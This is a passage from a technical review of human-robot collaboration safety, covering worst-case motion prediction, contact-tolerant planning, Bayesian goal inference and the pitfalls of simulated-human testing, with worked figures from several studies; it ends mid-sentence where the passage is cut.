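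Worst-case prediction applies the reasoning behind the protective distance to the actual shapes of the person and the robot. The controller calculates the space each part of the person's body could reach before the robot arm can stop, instead of keeping one distance from the whole person.

A version by Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, encloses the person's hands in spheres and their arms, torso and head in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Its only assumption about movement is a top speed of 2 metres per second in any direction, so the radius of every shape grows by 20 centimetres for each tenth of a second that the controller looks ahead.

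The method forecasts movement only for the time it needs to bring the arm to rest, because the forecast's volume grows much faster than its radius. A forecast for the next two seconds would cover the whole bench. The longest stop in the experiment took 0.174 seconds, and sensing and computing added another 0.012. Even in that time, a sphere of radius 10 centimetres around a hand would grow to a radius of 47 centimetres and fill about a hundred times its original volume.

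The arm moves in short increments, and the controller verifies each one before the arm carries it out:

1. The controller plans the next increment along the arm's path and adds a stopping manoeuvre to the end of it.
2. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through during both, and the space the person could reach before the arm comes to rest.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm may carry out the increment.
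4. If they do overlap, the arm instead carries out the stopping manoeuvre from the previous plan, which has already passed the same check.

The arm starts at rest and never begins an increment without a verified way to stop at the end of it, so the controller doesn't have to work out how to stop during an emergency. While the arm is stopping, the controller keeps looking for a safe way to speed up again. As a result, the arm moves at full speed when the person is far away, slows down when they are fairly close and stops when they are very close, all without leaving its path.

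### How the method worked with people

Pereira and colleagues tested this arm with 28 people aged 22 to 30 who had little or no experience of robots. Each person assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle at a table, fetching the pieces one at a time from the arm's base while the arm made short outward and inward movements at three positions, in random order. Fifteen people worked with the worst-case method and 13 with a comparison method, over 12 trials on three days.

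The study compared worst-case prediction with a virtual cage, which enclosed the arm's whole workspace plus 0.372 metres, the distance a person moving at 2 metres per second covers in 0.186 seconds. The arm stopped if any tracked part of the person entered the cage. This is cruder than speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm can keep working at a lower speed, so the study does not show how much worst-case prediction would improve on an arm that uses the protective distance formula.

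The robot lost a median of 36.2 seconds per trial to slowing and stopping with worst-case prediction, compared with 56.6 seconds with the cage, a reduction of 36%. The reduction was about as large on the last day as on the first, so it did not depend on people being new to the robot.

People did not work measurably faster with worst-case prediction than with the cage. Their median time to finish the puzzle was 137.4 seconds with worst-case prediction and 128.5 seconds with the cage. The difference was not statistically significant, but times varied so much between people that a study of this size could easily miss a real delay of several seconds. On this evidence, a factory that cares mainly about its workers' time would have little reason to switch from the cage to worst-case prediction.

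After one trial, the two groups gave similar ratings of how safe they felt. After twelve, both groups felt safer than at the start, but the people working with the cage felt safer than the others. One possible reason Pereira and colleagues give is that the caged arm stopped earlier and farther away. Six of the 15 people in the worst-case group said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 in the other group.

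Some people adapted by predicting the robot's movements. One participant reported taking pieces from one side when the arm was moving toward the other, which helped with the worst-case method but would have made no difference with the cage. Another suggested that the robot could be more efficient if it learned to recognise people's movements and avoid them. Even with worst-case prediction, the arm lost about 36 seconds, a quarter of each trial, so a robot that could predict which piece the person wanted next would have saved roughly that much time at most. It would probably have saved less, since all the pieces lay at the arm's base.

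### What the guarantee covers

The arm is guaranteed to be at rest before the person can touch it. This guarantee does not cover stress, or injuries from walking into a stationary arm.

It also holds only if the person moves no faster than the assumed speed. In the worked example, a hand moving at 2 metres per second instead of 1.6 would travel an extra 0.16 metres before the robot stopped, using up most of the 0.2-metre margin. At 2.1 metres per second the margin would be gone. Sensing errors, which the margin is meant to absorb, could exhaust it at a lower speed. Assuming 2 metres per second from the start would restore the full margin but increase the protective distance from 1.09 to 1.25 metres.

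Delays have a similar effect. The jigsaw study had a delay of only 12 milliseconds because it used a motion-capture system that recorded reflective markers on people's bodies 250 times a second. A camera system with a delay of 100 milliseconds would add almost 18 centimetres to the radius of every shape around the person. Pereira and colleagues recommend considering another method, such as power and force limiting, when the delay is too long.

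The system must also detect everyone. If the software detects a sensor fault or cannot confirm that it has found every person nearby, the arm performs its stopping manoeuvre. But if someone is hidden behind a cabinet and the software reports with high confidence that the room is empty, the controller will keep approving movements. It will also keep approving them if the arm's own figures are wrong, for example if a braking time measured with an empty gripper is used for a heavy load.

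None of these assumptions concerns the person's goal, so the guarantee still holds if the worker at the bins changes their mind, drops a screw or lunges for the wrong part.

### Where the efficiency goes

An arm that has these protections but doesn't model human goals loses time when it slows down, stops, or waits for someone standing in its path. In the 15,000-second simulations in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance*, the baseline arm followed the standard speed limit and averaged 15% of its planned speed. It completed 41 laps of its pick-and-place route, or about one every six minutes. The more accurate of the two alternative controllers discussed earlier completed a lap every 19 seconds, but unlike the baseline it missed some of its waypoints.

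Neither alternative estimates the person's goal. Both use measurements of the person's movement, while the baseline assumes a constant approach at 1.6 metres per second. They can also steer the arm off its path, while the baseline can only slow it down. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences, but in either case the baseline is too weak for a fair comparison between goal-blind and goal-inferring arms.

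Part of the gap may be due to the simulation. Every controller was tested against the same recording of a person, who could not step back or wait for the arm to pass. A real operator might sometimes have given way, which would have helped an arm that could not leave its path.

The faster controllers also make a less cautious assumption, that the person's measured acceleration stays constant. They use it to predict the smallest distance that will occur while the arm brakes. If the person suddenly changes direction, the safety margin and the controller's 500 updates per second have to compensate for the error. Worst-case prediction doesn't need this assumption because its growing shapes include every change of direction.

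Blocked paths are a particular problem for an arm that can change only its speed, because a worker who leans across its path can stop it for as long as they stay there. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't replan the path or learn from the person's movements, and that doing both would help when someone blocks the arm repeatedly and predictably. Mobile robots in crowds have an equivalent problem, called freezing, which a later section covers.

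Changing the layout can recover some of the lost time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* proposes tracking where people stand in a robot's work area, redrawing the safety fields from a heat map of their positions, and comparing the old and new layouts on cost, cycle time and use of space. This method accounts for people's habits over many shifts, but it does not estimate what anyone wants at a given moment.

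Even if the arm knew that the worker wanted bin 3, it would still have to keep the same protective distance from their hand at any given speed. Knowing the goal could only help it make better choices within those limits, such as fetching a part from bin 6 first so that it never came close enough to have to slow down. Pereira and colleagues designed their safety check to run alongside an ordinary planner, so the planner can use a guess about the goal to choose where to go, and the safety check can still stop the arm if the guess is wrong. A later section describes experiments in which prediction reduced the number of stops.

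### Treating harmless contact as safe

A robot cannot always avoid contact with people. One that helps someone put on a jacket has to bring its gripper close to their arm because the armhole is narrow. In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot should count as safe if it either avoids a collision or ensures that any collision is harmless.

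They measure the possible harm by an "impact potential", which depends on the masses of the robot and the hand, how much they bounce apart, and their relative velocity:

impact potential = (1 + e) × relative speed ÷ (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here m_R and m_H are the masses of the robot and the hand, and e is the coefficient of restitution, which is 0 if they do not bounce and 1 if they bounce perfectly. Li and colleagues call the result a force, but it has the units of an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The important variable for the planner is relative speed. If the gripper and the hand each move at 0.5 metres per second in the same direction, the impact potential is zero. If they meet head-on at those speeds, it is twice what it would be if the hand were stationary.

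The planner learns from recorded examples how the hand tends to move and predicts a region of likely positions and another of likely velocities for each of the next few steps. At every step, the robot must either stay out of the predicted positions or keep its impact potential below a limit for all the predicted velocities. Each plan ends with the robot at rest, so if the planner can't find a new one, the robot follows the last good plan and stops, much like the arm in the jigsaw study.

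Li and colleagues first tested the planner in a two-dimensional simulation with 15 kinds of human behaviour, including moving toward the robot and moving away from it. They compared it with a version that had to avoid all collisions. Neither version caused an unsafe collision. The planner that allowed harmless contact reached its goal in significantly fewer steps, and a looser limit on impact reduced the number further. But each step took longer to plan, which could cancel the benefit for a robot that has to replan many times a second.

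A real robot then pulled a sleeveless jacket onto a person's arm while keeping its gripper within 8 centimetres of the arm. The planner that allowed harmless contact finished in 29.30 seconds and 11 steps. The version that had to avoid contact took 223.52 seconds and 49 steps, because it needed much more data before its predicted regions were small enough for the gripper to stay outside them and still be close to the arm. The sevenfold difference in time shows that the definition of safety can matter a great deal, but the robot dressed only one person, so the result is a poor estimate of the difference for other people.

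Industrial limits on contact follow similar logic, but they would not apply to this robot. The standard's scope excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, and consumer products, according to ISO's summary (2025). ANSI notes that designers can still use the safety principles of the ISO 10218 series for robots outside its scope.

Unlike worst-case prediction, the planner guarantees a high probability of safety over the whole task. This is stronger than guaranteeing the same probability at each step. If failures were independent, a 1% chance of failure at each of 49 steps would give a 39% chance of failure over the task. But the guarantee requires very wide predicted regions. Li and colleagues used narrower ones in their experiments so that the robot could finish, and the guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to the results above.

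The dressing planner also relies on a simplified model of the person, which treats the hand as a point and assumes that the elbow never bends and the shoulder stays still. The planner assumes that the person will not injure themselves on a stationary robot and that they will keep moving smoothly even during a collision. Li and colleagues consider smooth movement realistic when the robot moves slowly and yields to contact.

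The most important assumption for a robot that does not model human goals is that the person behaves deterministically, meaning that whenever the hand and the robot are in the same positions, the hand makes the same next movement. This is plausible for someone who is only trying to push an arm through a sleeve. It fails if they sometimes stop to scratch their nose, because the same positions can then lead to different movements depending on the person's goal, which the model does not include.

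## Building a goal-inferring robot for comparison

To measure what a robot loses by not modeling a person's goal, a test needs a second robot that estimates the goal and is otherwise the same. A common way to build one is Bayesian goal inference, which starts with a list of goals the person might have and updates the probability of each as the person moves. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes this as planning in reverse, because it works back from the person's movements to the goal that would explain them.

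### How the inference works

Besides the list of goals, the method needs a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the probability of each goal before the person moves. If the worker at the bins takes parts from all six equally often, each bin has a prior of 1/6. The likelihood is how probable an observed step would be if the person had a particular goal. After each step, the robot multiplies the probability of every goal by the likelihood of that step, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

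new P(goal) ∝ P(step | goal) × old P(goal)

The likelihood contains the method's main assumption about people, which is that they tend to choose steps that bring them closer to their goal but don't always do so. A simple version is:

P(step | goal) = exp(β × progress toward the goal) ÷ Z

Progress is how many metres closer the step brings the person to the goal. Z is the sum of exp(β × progress) over all the steps the person could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of those steps add up to 1. Beta (β) sets how strongly the person favours efficient steps. At β = 0, every step is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal from watching the person. At a very high β, the person almost always takes the best step available.

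Liu and colleagues' robot for their online game uses the same form, but replaces progress with a value that combines a reward for reaching the task and a running penalty for the remaining distance. Like progress, this value rises as the person gets closer.

### A worked example with two goals

Suppose a person is walking to either A or B, the priors are equal, and Z is the same for both goals. Z is roughly equal when both goals are far away and the person can step in any direction. It then cancels out, and only the difference in progress matters. If each step brings the person 0.4 metres more progress toward A than toward B, it multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4β). After n steps:

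P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.4βn))

| Steps observed | P(A) at β = 2 | P(A) at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.69 |

With β = 0.2, the robot needs 30 steps to become as confident as it would after three steps with β = 2. The prior matters too. If the person goes to A only 10% of the time, three steps at β = 2 raise the probability of A to 0.55 instead of 0.92.

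In this example, β is measured per metre, and a β of 2 per metre equals 0.02 per centimetre. A designer who copies the number from a study that uses different units, or a different measure of progress, will get a robot that behaves differently.

The evidence rarely builds up as steadily as it does here. Suppose the worker's tray is directly opposite bin 3 and 60 centimetres from it, with bin 4 another 20 centimetres to the side. When a hand moving straight to bin 3 is halfway there, it has made only 2.8 centimetres more progress toward bin 3 than toward bin 4. By the end of the reach, the difference is 16.8 centimetres. About five-sixths of the evidence therefore arrives in the second half of the movement, when the arm has less time to respond.

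Tasks made of separate actions have the same problem when goals share their first steps, as pancakes and muffins do. Ghose and colleagues argue that passive observation is too slow in these cases and propose that the robot steer the person toward "critical decision points", where different goals call for different next actions. For example, a cooking robot might do the steps that many recipes share and leave the person the steps that reveal the recipe. This complicates a comparison with a goal-blind robot, because the goal-inferring robot now changes what the person does as well as estimating what they want.

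Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of progress when something is in the way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an agent moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. When a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one goal, people who saw the agent go around the wall thought that goal less likely. A robot can draw the same conclusion if it measures distance along the shortest available route. The model's probabilities closely matched people's judgments of cartoon agents, but this doesn't show that the method identifies real people's goals correctly.

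The version that best matched those ratings let the agent change its goal along the way. According to *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), most work on goal inference in human-robot collaboration assumes a fixed goal.

### Choosing beta

A designer can estimate β by asking people to pursue a goal the robot already knows, then finding the value that makes their behaviour most probable. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on robots that learn people's preferences from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, using a likelihood of the same form. In simulations, a β fitted to a small amount of calibration data worked about as well as the true value, and much better than a default of 1 when the simulated people made many mistakes.

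If calibration isn't possible, Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a β that is too low rather than too high, because a high value makes the robot draw overconfident conclusions from mistakes. Suppose the person walking to A steps around a chair and makes 0.4 metres more progress toward B on that step. The step cuts the odds of A by more than half at β = 2, but by only about 8% at β = 0.2. However, a low β also makes the robot slower to infer the goal. In a shared task, a robot that is still only 56% sure after three steps may have missed its chance to help.

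No single value of β describes people fully. A model with a single β treats the detour around the chair as random noise, although the person had a good reason for it. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) argues that this mismatch between model and behaviour holds back human-robot collaboration in particular. Some robots adjust β as they watch the person and use it as a measure of confidence in the model, which a later section covers.

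### Turning the estimate into a plan

The robot in the online game acts on the most probable goal, however probable it is. In the two-goal example, it would act the same way whether that goal's probability was 0.56 or 0.92, so the choice of β would make no difference. β matters more for a robot that waits until it is confident or that weighs several goals against each other.

Liu and colleagues connect the estimate to the robot's plan as follows:

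1. At the start, the robot divides all the tasks between itself and the person, and puts them in the order that would finish the job soonest.
2. As the person moves, the robot updates the probability of each remaining task being their goal.
3. If the most probable goal doesn't fit the plan, the robot calculates a new plan in which that goal is the person's next task.
4. The robot heads for the first task in its own share, and keeps checking its estimate on the way.

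Each time it plans, the robot assumes that the person will behave optimally after their next task. People often won't, but the robot can replan when they deviate from the plan.

A small example shows why timing matters. A person and a robot stand together with one crate 4 metres to their left and another 4 metres to their right. Both move at 1 metre per second, and the job ends when between them they have visited both crates. The robot plans to go right while the person goes left, which would take 4 seconds, but the person goes right.

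A reactive robot also goes right and replans only when the person arrives. The left crate is then 8 metres away, so the job takes 12 seconds. A predictive robot that recognises the person's goal after 1 second turns back and finishes in 6 seconds. An oracle robot goes left immediately and finishes in 4 seconds.

A wrong guess also wastes time. If the person follows the original plan but the predictive robot spends the first second going the wrong way, the job takes 6 seconds instead of 4. That 2-second loss is smaller than the 6 seconds a correct guess saved, so a robot can guess wrong fairly often and still save time overall, as long as it corrects its mistakes quickly.

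Robots that never correct their guesses do much worse. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes simulations in which a helper fetched keys and opened doors for an "actor" trying to reach one of several rooms. One helper kept updating the probability of each goal and chose the action with the best expected benefit across all of them. Two others committed permanently to one goal, one after observing six actions and the other once a goal's probability passed a threshold. A fourth chose actions the same way as the first but always gave every goal equal probability, which made it goal-blind.

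When the actor always moved efficiently, it needed about 40 steps without help. The helper that kept updating saved an average of 13.7 steps, the threshold helper 12.0, the goal-blind helper 10.1 and the six-action helper 9.9. Shen and colleagues then made the actor choose random actions 10% to 50% of the time. The committed helpers did worse than the goal-blind one in nine of ten comparisons. The helper that kept updating still beat the goal-blind one at every noise level, but by only 1.2 to 3.8 steps.

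This makes the goal-blind helper with equal probabilities a hard baseline to beat, and a good one to copy. If a goal-inferring robot does worse, the problem may be how it uses its estimate of the goal rather than the estimate itself. A robot with the same planner but a random goal is another useful control. In *Smart Help* (2024), a simulated household helper of this kind did about as well as one that acted at random, so the planner was evidently of little use without the right goal. A helper that knew the true goal completed the task better and faster than the others.

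It is easy to list six bins but hard to list everything someone might want in a kitchen. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to propose goals and a planner to reject those that don't fit the person's actions. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, which also takes images, to produce the possible goals and their probabilities. The training rewards goals that make the person's observed actions likely, with a bonus for spreading probability over several goals so that the model doesn't settle on one too early. A workbench test with a short, known list of goals doesn't need either method, and the simple calculation is easier to check.

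### The experiment with people

Liu and colleagues recruited 234 people to test their robot through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They excluded 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error, which left 196. Participants earned a bonus for finishing quickly.

Each of the 15 layouts had five or six tasks, shown as circles on the screen. Either the human's avatar or the robot's could complete some of the tasks alone by reaching them. The rest were joint tasks that needed both avatars at once, so whichever arrived first had to wait. The participant clicked on a task to send their avatar there, while the robot went to a task it chose.

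Every participant played each layout once with each of three robots, for 45 trials in total. All participants played with the fixed and reactive robots. The third robot was the oracle for half of them and the predictive robot, which used Bayesian inference, for the other half. The robots had different colours, and their order varied.

The human's avatar followed a curve that veered to one side before turning toward the chosen task. Liu and colleagues added the curve because the predictive robot would otherwise have identified almost every goal immediately and behaved much like the oracle. With the curve, the robot's error rate averaged 27% and ranged from 15% to 41% across the layouts.

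The table compares each robot with the reactive one. The ratings combine questions about fluency, trust, capability and similar qualities on a seven-point scale.

| Robot | Completion time | Human and robot went for the same task | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 s slower | 18.1% | 0.72 lower |
| Reactive | – | 14.6% | – |
| Predictive | 0.47 s faster | 8.6% | 0.91 higher |
| Oracle | 0.69 s faster | 1.5% | 1.44 higher |

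The robots ranked differently by number of tasks completed. Of 39 tasks that one avatar could do alone, the predictive robot completed 1.7 more than the oracle. Liu and colleagues suggest that when the predictive robot inferred the wrong goal, it may have gone to do another of these tasks. A robot that does more of the work therefore does not necessarily make the team faster.

### Estimating the cost of missing the goal

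The reactive robot is the better of the two robots that do not model human goals, so comparing it with the oracle gives this experiment's best estimate of the time lost by not modeling them. The oracle was 0.69 seconds faster per trial, or between 0.12 and 0.14 seconds per task. The predictive robot was 0.47 seconds faster per trial than the reactive robot, so inferring goals recovered about 68% of the lost time. Given the standard errors, the true share could plausibly be between 54% and 82%.

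Using the fixed robot as the baseline would have put the time lost at 0.52 + 0.69 = 1.21 seconds and the share recovered at 82%, but it would have attributed the gains from ordinary replanning to goal inference.

Inferring the human's goal did less to prevent conflicts than to save time. When the robot knew the goal, the share of tasks that both it and the human went for fell from 14.6% to 1.5%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points. The predictive robot achieved 6 points of that drop, or 46%. If the same pattern held at a real workbench, a robot could recover most of the lost time and still leave more than half of the avoidable conflicts.

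If conflicts are a good proxy for risk, the oracle was both faster and safer than the reactive robot. To match the oracle's 1.5% conflict rate, a robot that does not model human goals would probably have needed to be more cautious than the reactive robot, and so slower. In this respect, 0.69 seconds may be an underestimate.

Another reason the gap between the predictive and reactive robots may overestimate the benefit of inferring goals is that the predictive robot also replanned while the person was moving. Liu and colleagues didn't test a robot that replanned continuously from the person's current position without estimating their goal. Such a robot might have closed some of the gap, so a new study should include one.

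### Why two estimates of the same gap differ

The time the predictive robot loses to its errors should be the difference between its time and the oracle's. The oracle was 0.69 seconds faster than the reactive robot, and the predictive robot was 0.47 seconds faster, which gives a difference of 0.22 seconds. But when Liu and colleagues compared the oracle and the predictive robot directly, the oracle was 0.34 seconds faster.

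The two numbers differ because no participant played with both robots. For both numbers to be correct, the oracle group must also have been about 0.12 seconds faster than the other group with the reactive robot, which was the same for everyone. That difference was not statistically significant, but it still affects the direct comparison. The subtraction removes it by comparing each group with itself.

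The better estimate is therefore 0.22 seconds, although its standard error is about 0.06 seconds. Using 0.34 seconds instead would mean that inference recovered 51% of the loss rather than 68%. Liu and colleagues could have avoided the problem by having every participant play with all four robots, but they did not want people to have to keep track of so many.

The ratings have a similar discrepancy. Comparing each robot's lead over the reactive robot puts the oracle 0.53 points above the predictive robot, but comparing the two directly gives 0.36. This implies that the oracle group rated the reactive robot about 0.17 points lower than the other group did, and they were also less likely to name it as their favourite. They may have judged it more harshly after playing with a robot that always had their correct goal. Ratings of a robot that does not model human goals can therefore depend on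 which other robots are in the study.

### How far the result applies

The experiment is good evidence that an imperfect estimate of a person's goal can save time. The comparisons with the reactive robot used the same people and layouts, and the differences were many times larger than their standard errors. It is much less certain how much time this would save outside the game.

Liu and colleagues chose layouts that would bring out differences between the predictive and reactive robots. They simulated a large number of random layouts and kept nine in which one robot ranked much better and six in which the other did. This made the experiment more sensitive, but it left out all the layouts in which inference would have made little difference, so the average over these 15 layouts does not estimate the average over ordinary work.

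The 27% error rate also depends partly on the study's design. Participants chose the task but didn't control the path, so the errors depended on the curve the researchers drew. A person moving their own hand might reveal the target sooner, or might hesitate and turn back. The robot also had a complete list of possible goals and the exact positions of both avatars. At a real workbench, an overhead camera can lose sight of a hand, and a worker can reach for something that isn't on the list.

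The game paused its clock while participants chose a task, but at a real bench time would pass and the robot would keep running while the person decided. The pause could favour either kind of robot. A goal-blind arm might use that time for its own work, while a goal-inferring arm would have no human movement to learn from until the person had chosen.

In the game, two avatars could reach the same circle without harm, and the bonus encouraged participants to hurry but not to keep their distance. A real robot arm would have to slow down or stop as a hand came near, so each conflict would cause a longer delay. Knowing the person's goal could therefore help more than it did in the game, but a wrong guess could also cause more stops. Only physical studies, which a later section covers, can show which effect is larger.

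### Work scheduled in advance

Liu and colleagues point out that adaptation may not help when a schedule already says who does what, as in some manufacturing. They cite *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014), in which 24 people built Lego kits with a mobile robot and a human assistant. Depending on the condition, the participant assigned all the tasks, chose only their own and left the rest to the robot, or let the robot assign everything. The robot decided the order of the work in all three conditions.

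Assembly took an average of 520 seconds when the robot assigned every task, 564 when the participant chose their own tasks and 582 when the participant assigned every task. Scheduling took another 30, 108 and 315 seconds. People were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned every task. The participants were mostly students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session, and Gombolay and colleagues caution that factory workers might feel differently about taking orders from a robot every day.

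None of these robots inferred goals from movement, so the study can't show whether a schedule works better than inference. The robot hardly needed to infer goals, because it told each person when to start their next task and they confirmed when they had started or finished. In effect, the schedule gave it much of the information an oracle robot would have.

But a schedule doesn't cover everything a worker does. If the worker at the bins is due to take a part from bin 3 but reaches for a dropped screw instead, an arm that relies on the schedule will have the wrong goal for the worker. A test on scheduled work should give the schedule to both the goal-blind robot and the goal-inferring one, so that any remaining difference between them comes from how well they handle departures from the schedule.

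## Testing in simulation

A simulated robot can hit a simulated person thousands of times without hurting anyone, and researchers can test every robot in a comparison on the same reach for the same bin. The simulation also specifies which bin the person wants, so researchers can give that information to an oracle robot, which they can't do at a real workbench. The weak point is the simulated person's behavior. A designer can replay recorded human movement, script the person's actions, or program the person to react to the robot, and this choice alone can change the measured risk several-fold.

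### Replaying recorded people

Suppose a motion-capture system records a worker filling a tray from the six bins with no arm present, and the simulator plays the recording back beside a simulated arm. The recording includes the worker's real speeds, hesitations and changes of mind, which a goal-inferring arm has to handle, and it shows where each reach ended. Fisac and colleagues used recorded walks in this way to test their simulated quadcopter.

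If the robot arm is already in bin 4, the recorded hand passes through it, and the simulator counts a collision that a real worker would probably have avoided by waiting.

Research on self-driving cars gives an idea of how large this error can be. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four driving systems through a total of 656 episodes built from recorded traffic, once with the other vehicles replayed and once with vehicles that braked when the car got in their way. Collisions that weren't the tested car's fault occurred in 195 episodes with replay and 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all the collisions that disappeared were rear-end collisions, in which a recorded vehicle drove into the tested car after it had slowed down or left its original path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault occurred in 113 episodes with replay and 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that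 could be due to chance.

A designer can therefore remove much of the false danger by logging who ran into whom. At the bins, the designer would separately count any contact in which the arm was at rest when the hand reached it. But replay can also understate danger, because a recording made without a robot doesn't show how people would react to one, such as by flinching or stepping backwards into the arm's path.

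Replay probably also exaggerates how much the arm's performance suffers when it doesn't know the worker's goal. The arm has to do all the avoiding, so knowing where the worker's hand is going helps more than it would beside a worker who sometimes waits. The recorded worker finishes at the same time whatever the arm does, so replay can't measure how much the arm delays them.

Replaying a real person's path is a useful check on a simulator. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, built a simulator from videos that people filmed while walking through cities. When the simulated robot followed the exact path of the person filming, the simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of episodes. The people filming presumably bumped into far fewer pedestrians, so some of the collisions must come from errors in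 the estimated positions, or from the size and shape that the simulator gives to people and the robot.

### Scripting a person

A script sets what the simulated person does and when. It can produce events too rare or dangerous to record, such as a hand entering a box while the arm lowers a knife into it. It can also send the person to a goal that isn't on the robot's list.

When simulated people follow a script, the test result depends on the designer's guesses about when people act. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared their own simulated pedestrians with scripted ones that stepped into the road at a trigger. The scripted pedestrians never collided with the car, but they stepped out even when the car was on a parallel road. A robot could score well against such pedestrians by learning the trigger.

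Simulations can combine scripts and recordings. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) uses between 8 and 15 motion-capture recordings for each of eight tasks beside a robot arm. In some tasks the person has to wait, for example until the arm hands over an object. During the wait, the simulator runs the recording slightly forwards and backwards so that the body keeps moving, then continues it normally once the arm has done its part. In an earlier simulator, HandoverSim, the human hand held out an object and then stayed completely still.

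This looks more natural, but the simulated person will wait forever. A real worker who has been holding out a part for ten seconds may change their mind, put it down and reach for something else. A slow arm that doesn't model the worker's goals would therefore look better in this test than at a real workbench.

### Programming a person who reacts

A common way to make simulated pedestrians react is the social force model, which treats each one as if forces pulled them toward their destination and pushed them away from obstacles and other people. If the robot also exerts a force, people move out of its way. A second method is to train a neural network on recorded pedestrian paths to predict each person's next steps from their recent movement and the robot's.

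Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared both methods with replay. They trained three versions of a robot, each with a different kind of simulated pedestrian, and tested every version with all three kinds in the same 2,155 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot hit a pedestrian.

| People in the test | Robot trained among recorded people | Robot trained among social-force people | Robot trained among network-driven people |
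|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 4.4% | 21.1% | 5.7% |
| Social-force | 1.8% | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| Network-driven | 4.1% | 21.8% | 5.2% |

Every robot's collision rate was about 60% lower among social-force people than among recorded people. The robot trained among social-force people did worst in all three tests, presumably because it had learned to rely on people giving way. A designer who trained and tested it only with social-force people would have measured a collision rate of 7.6% and had no reason to suspect that it could reach 21%. Real pedestrians don't always cooperate, as a later section describes.

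The network-driven people also received the robot's position, but they produced almost the same collision rates as the recordings. A test report should therefore include how strongly simulated people react to the robot, not just whether they can, for instance by giving the share of encounters in which they slowed down or moved aside.

That strength is often an adjustable setting. In *Apollo World* (2026), a driving simulator, the tested car's collision rate in dense traffic rose from 2.1% with the most conservative setting for other vehicles to 3.8% with the default and 15.6% with the most aggressive. Simulated traffic that moves more realistically does not always react better to the tested car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that one traffic model matched recorded driving less closely than another, yet had fewer collisions when the tested car departed from the recording.

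Some designers simulate people differently in training and testing. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated people can't see the robot during training, so it has to avoid them without their help. They can see it during testing, which is meant to be more realistic but also makes the test easier than the training. A cautious designer would report results with the robot both visible and invisible.

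If the simulator moves a reactive person with the same formula and the same β that the robot uses to infer goals, the robot's model of the person is exactly right, and goal inference will look better than it would with real people. The simulated person should follow a different model from the one the robot uses, or at least have a different β.

### A procedure for comparing robots

A simulated comparison at the bins could go as follows:

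1. Choose the scenes before testing any robot, and give every robot the same ones, with the same starting positions, tasks and random numbers.
2. Run each scene with a good goal-blind robot, the goal-inferring robot and the oracle robot, and once with no robot.
3. Repeat everything with at least two kinds of simulated people, including one that never gives way.
4. Include scenes in which the person's goal is not on the robot's list, and report them separately.
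5. Decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a contact.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for the first three steps in *PopNavShift*, although none of their robots infers goals. They created 312 encounters between a mobile robot and pedestrians, and ran each with every combination of three robot controllers and eight populations of simulated people, for 7,488 runs. Another 2,496 runs had no robot. They calculated the delay the robot caused, which replay can't measure, by subtracting a pedestrian's time without the robot from their time with it. Runs in which the robot failed to arrive counted as the full 45-second time limit in its average, so a robot couldn't improve its score by freezing.

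The choice of simulated population considerably affected how the controllers ranked. In one test, Tan and colleagues kept the same 202 fictional people and changed only how much of a hurry the people were in. This reversed the order of two controllers in 8.6% of comparisons of the robot's travel time and 22.4% of comparisons of the average delay to pedestrians. A language model had supplied the people's habits by answering questions about encounters with robots, and the researchers did not calibrate its answers against real pedestrians. The percentages therefore show the risk of relying on one population, but they are poor estimates of how often a real crowd would change the ranking.

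The oracle should receive only the person's goal. If it also receives the rest of the recording during replay, it has the exact path and timing of the hand, and the measured loss from not having the goal will include the value of perfect motion prediction. With a reactive person, the arm's actions may change the goal, so the simulator has to update the oracle as soon as that happens.

For goals outside the list, the simulated worker could reach for a dropped screw between bins 3 and 4, or start a reach and give up. The oracle must know about these goals too. If these scenes were averaged with the others, the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of how many to include. It is better to calculate how common such goals would have to be before inference stopped helping. If inference saves 0.8 seconds per trip when the goal is on the list and loses 1.2 seconds when it isn't, it breaks even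 when 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1.2) = 40% of goals are off the list. The same calculation for contacts could give a much lower figure, and the lower of the two should be the limit for using inference.

### How many runs rare contacts require

If a robot touches the person in a fraction p of runs, the chance of no contact in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5% at 2,995 runs. About 3,000 runs without contact therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, n runs without contact support a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

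A single contact doesn't rule out the claim, but more runs are then necessary:

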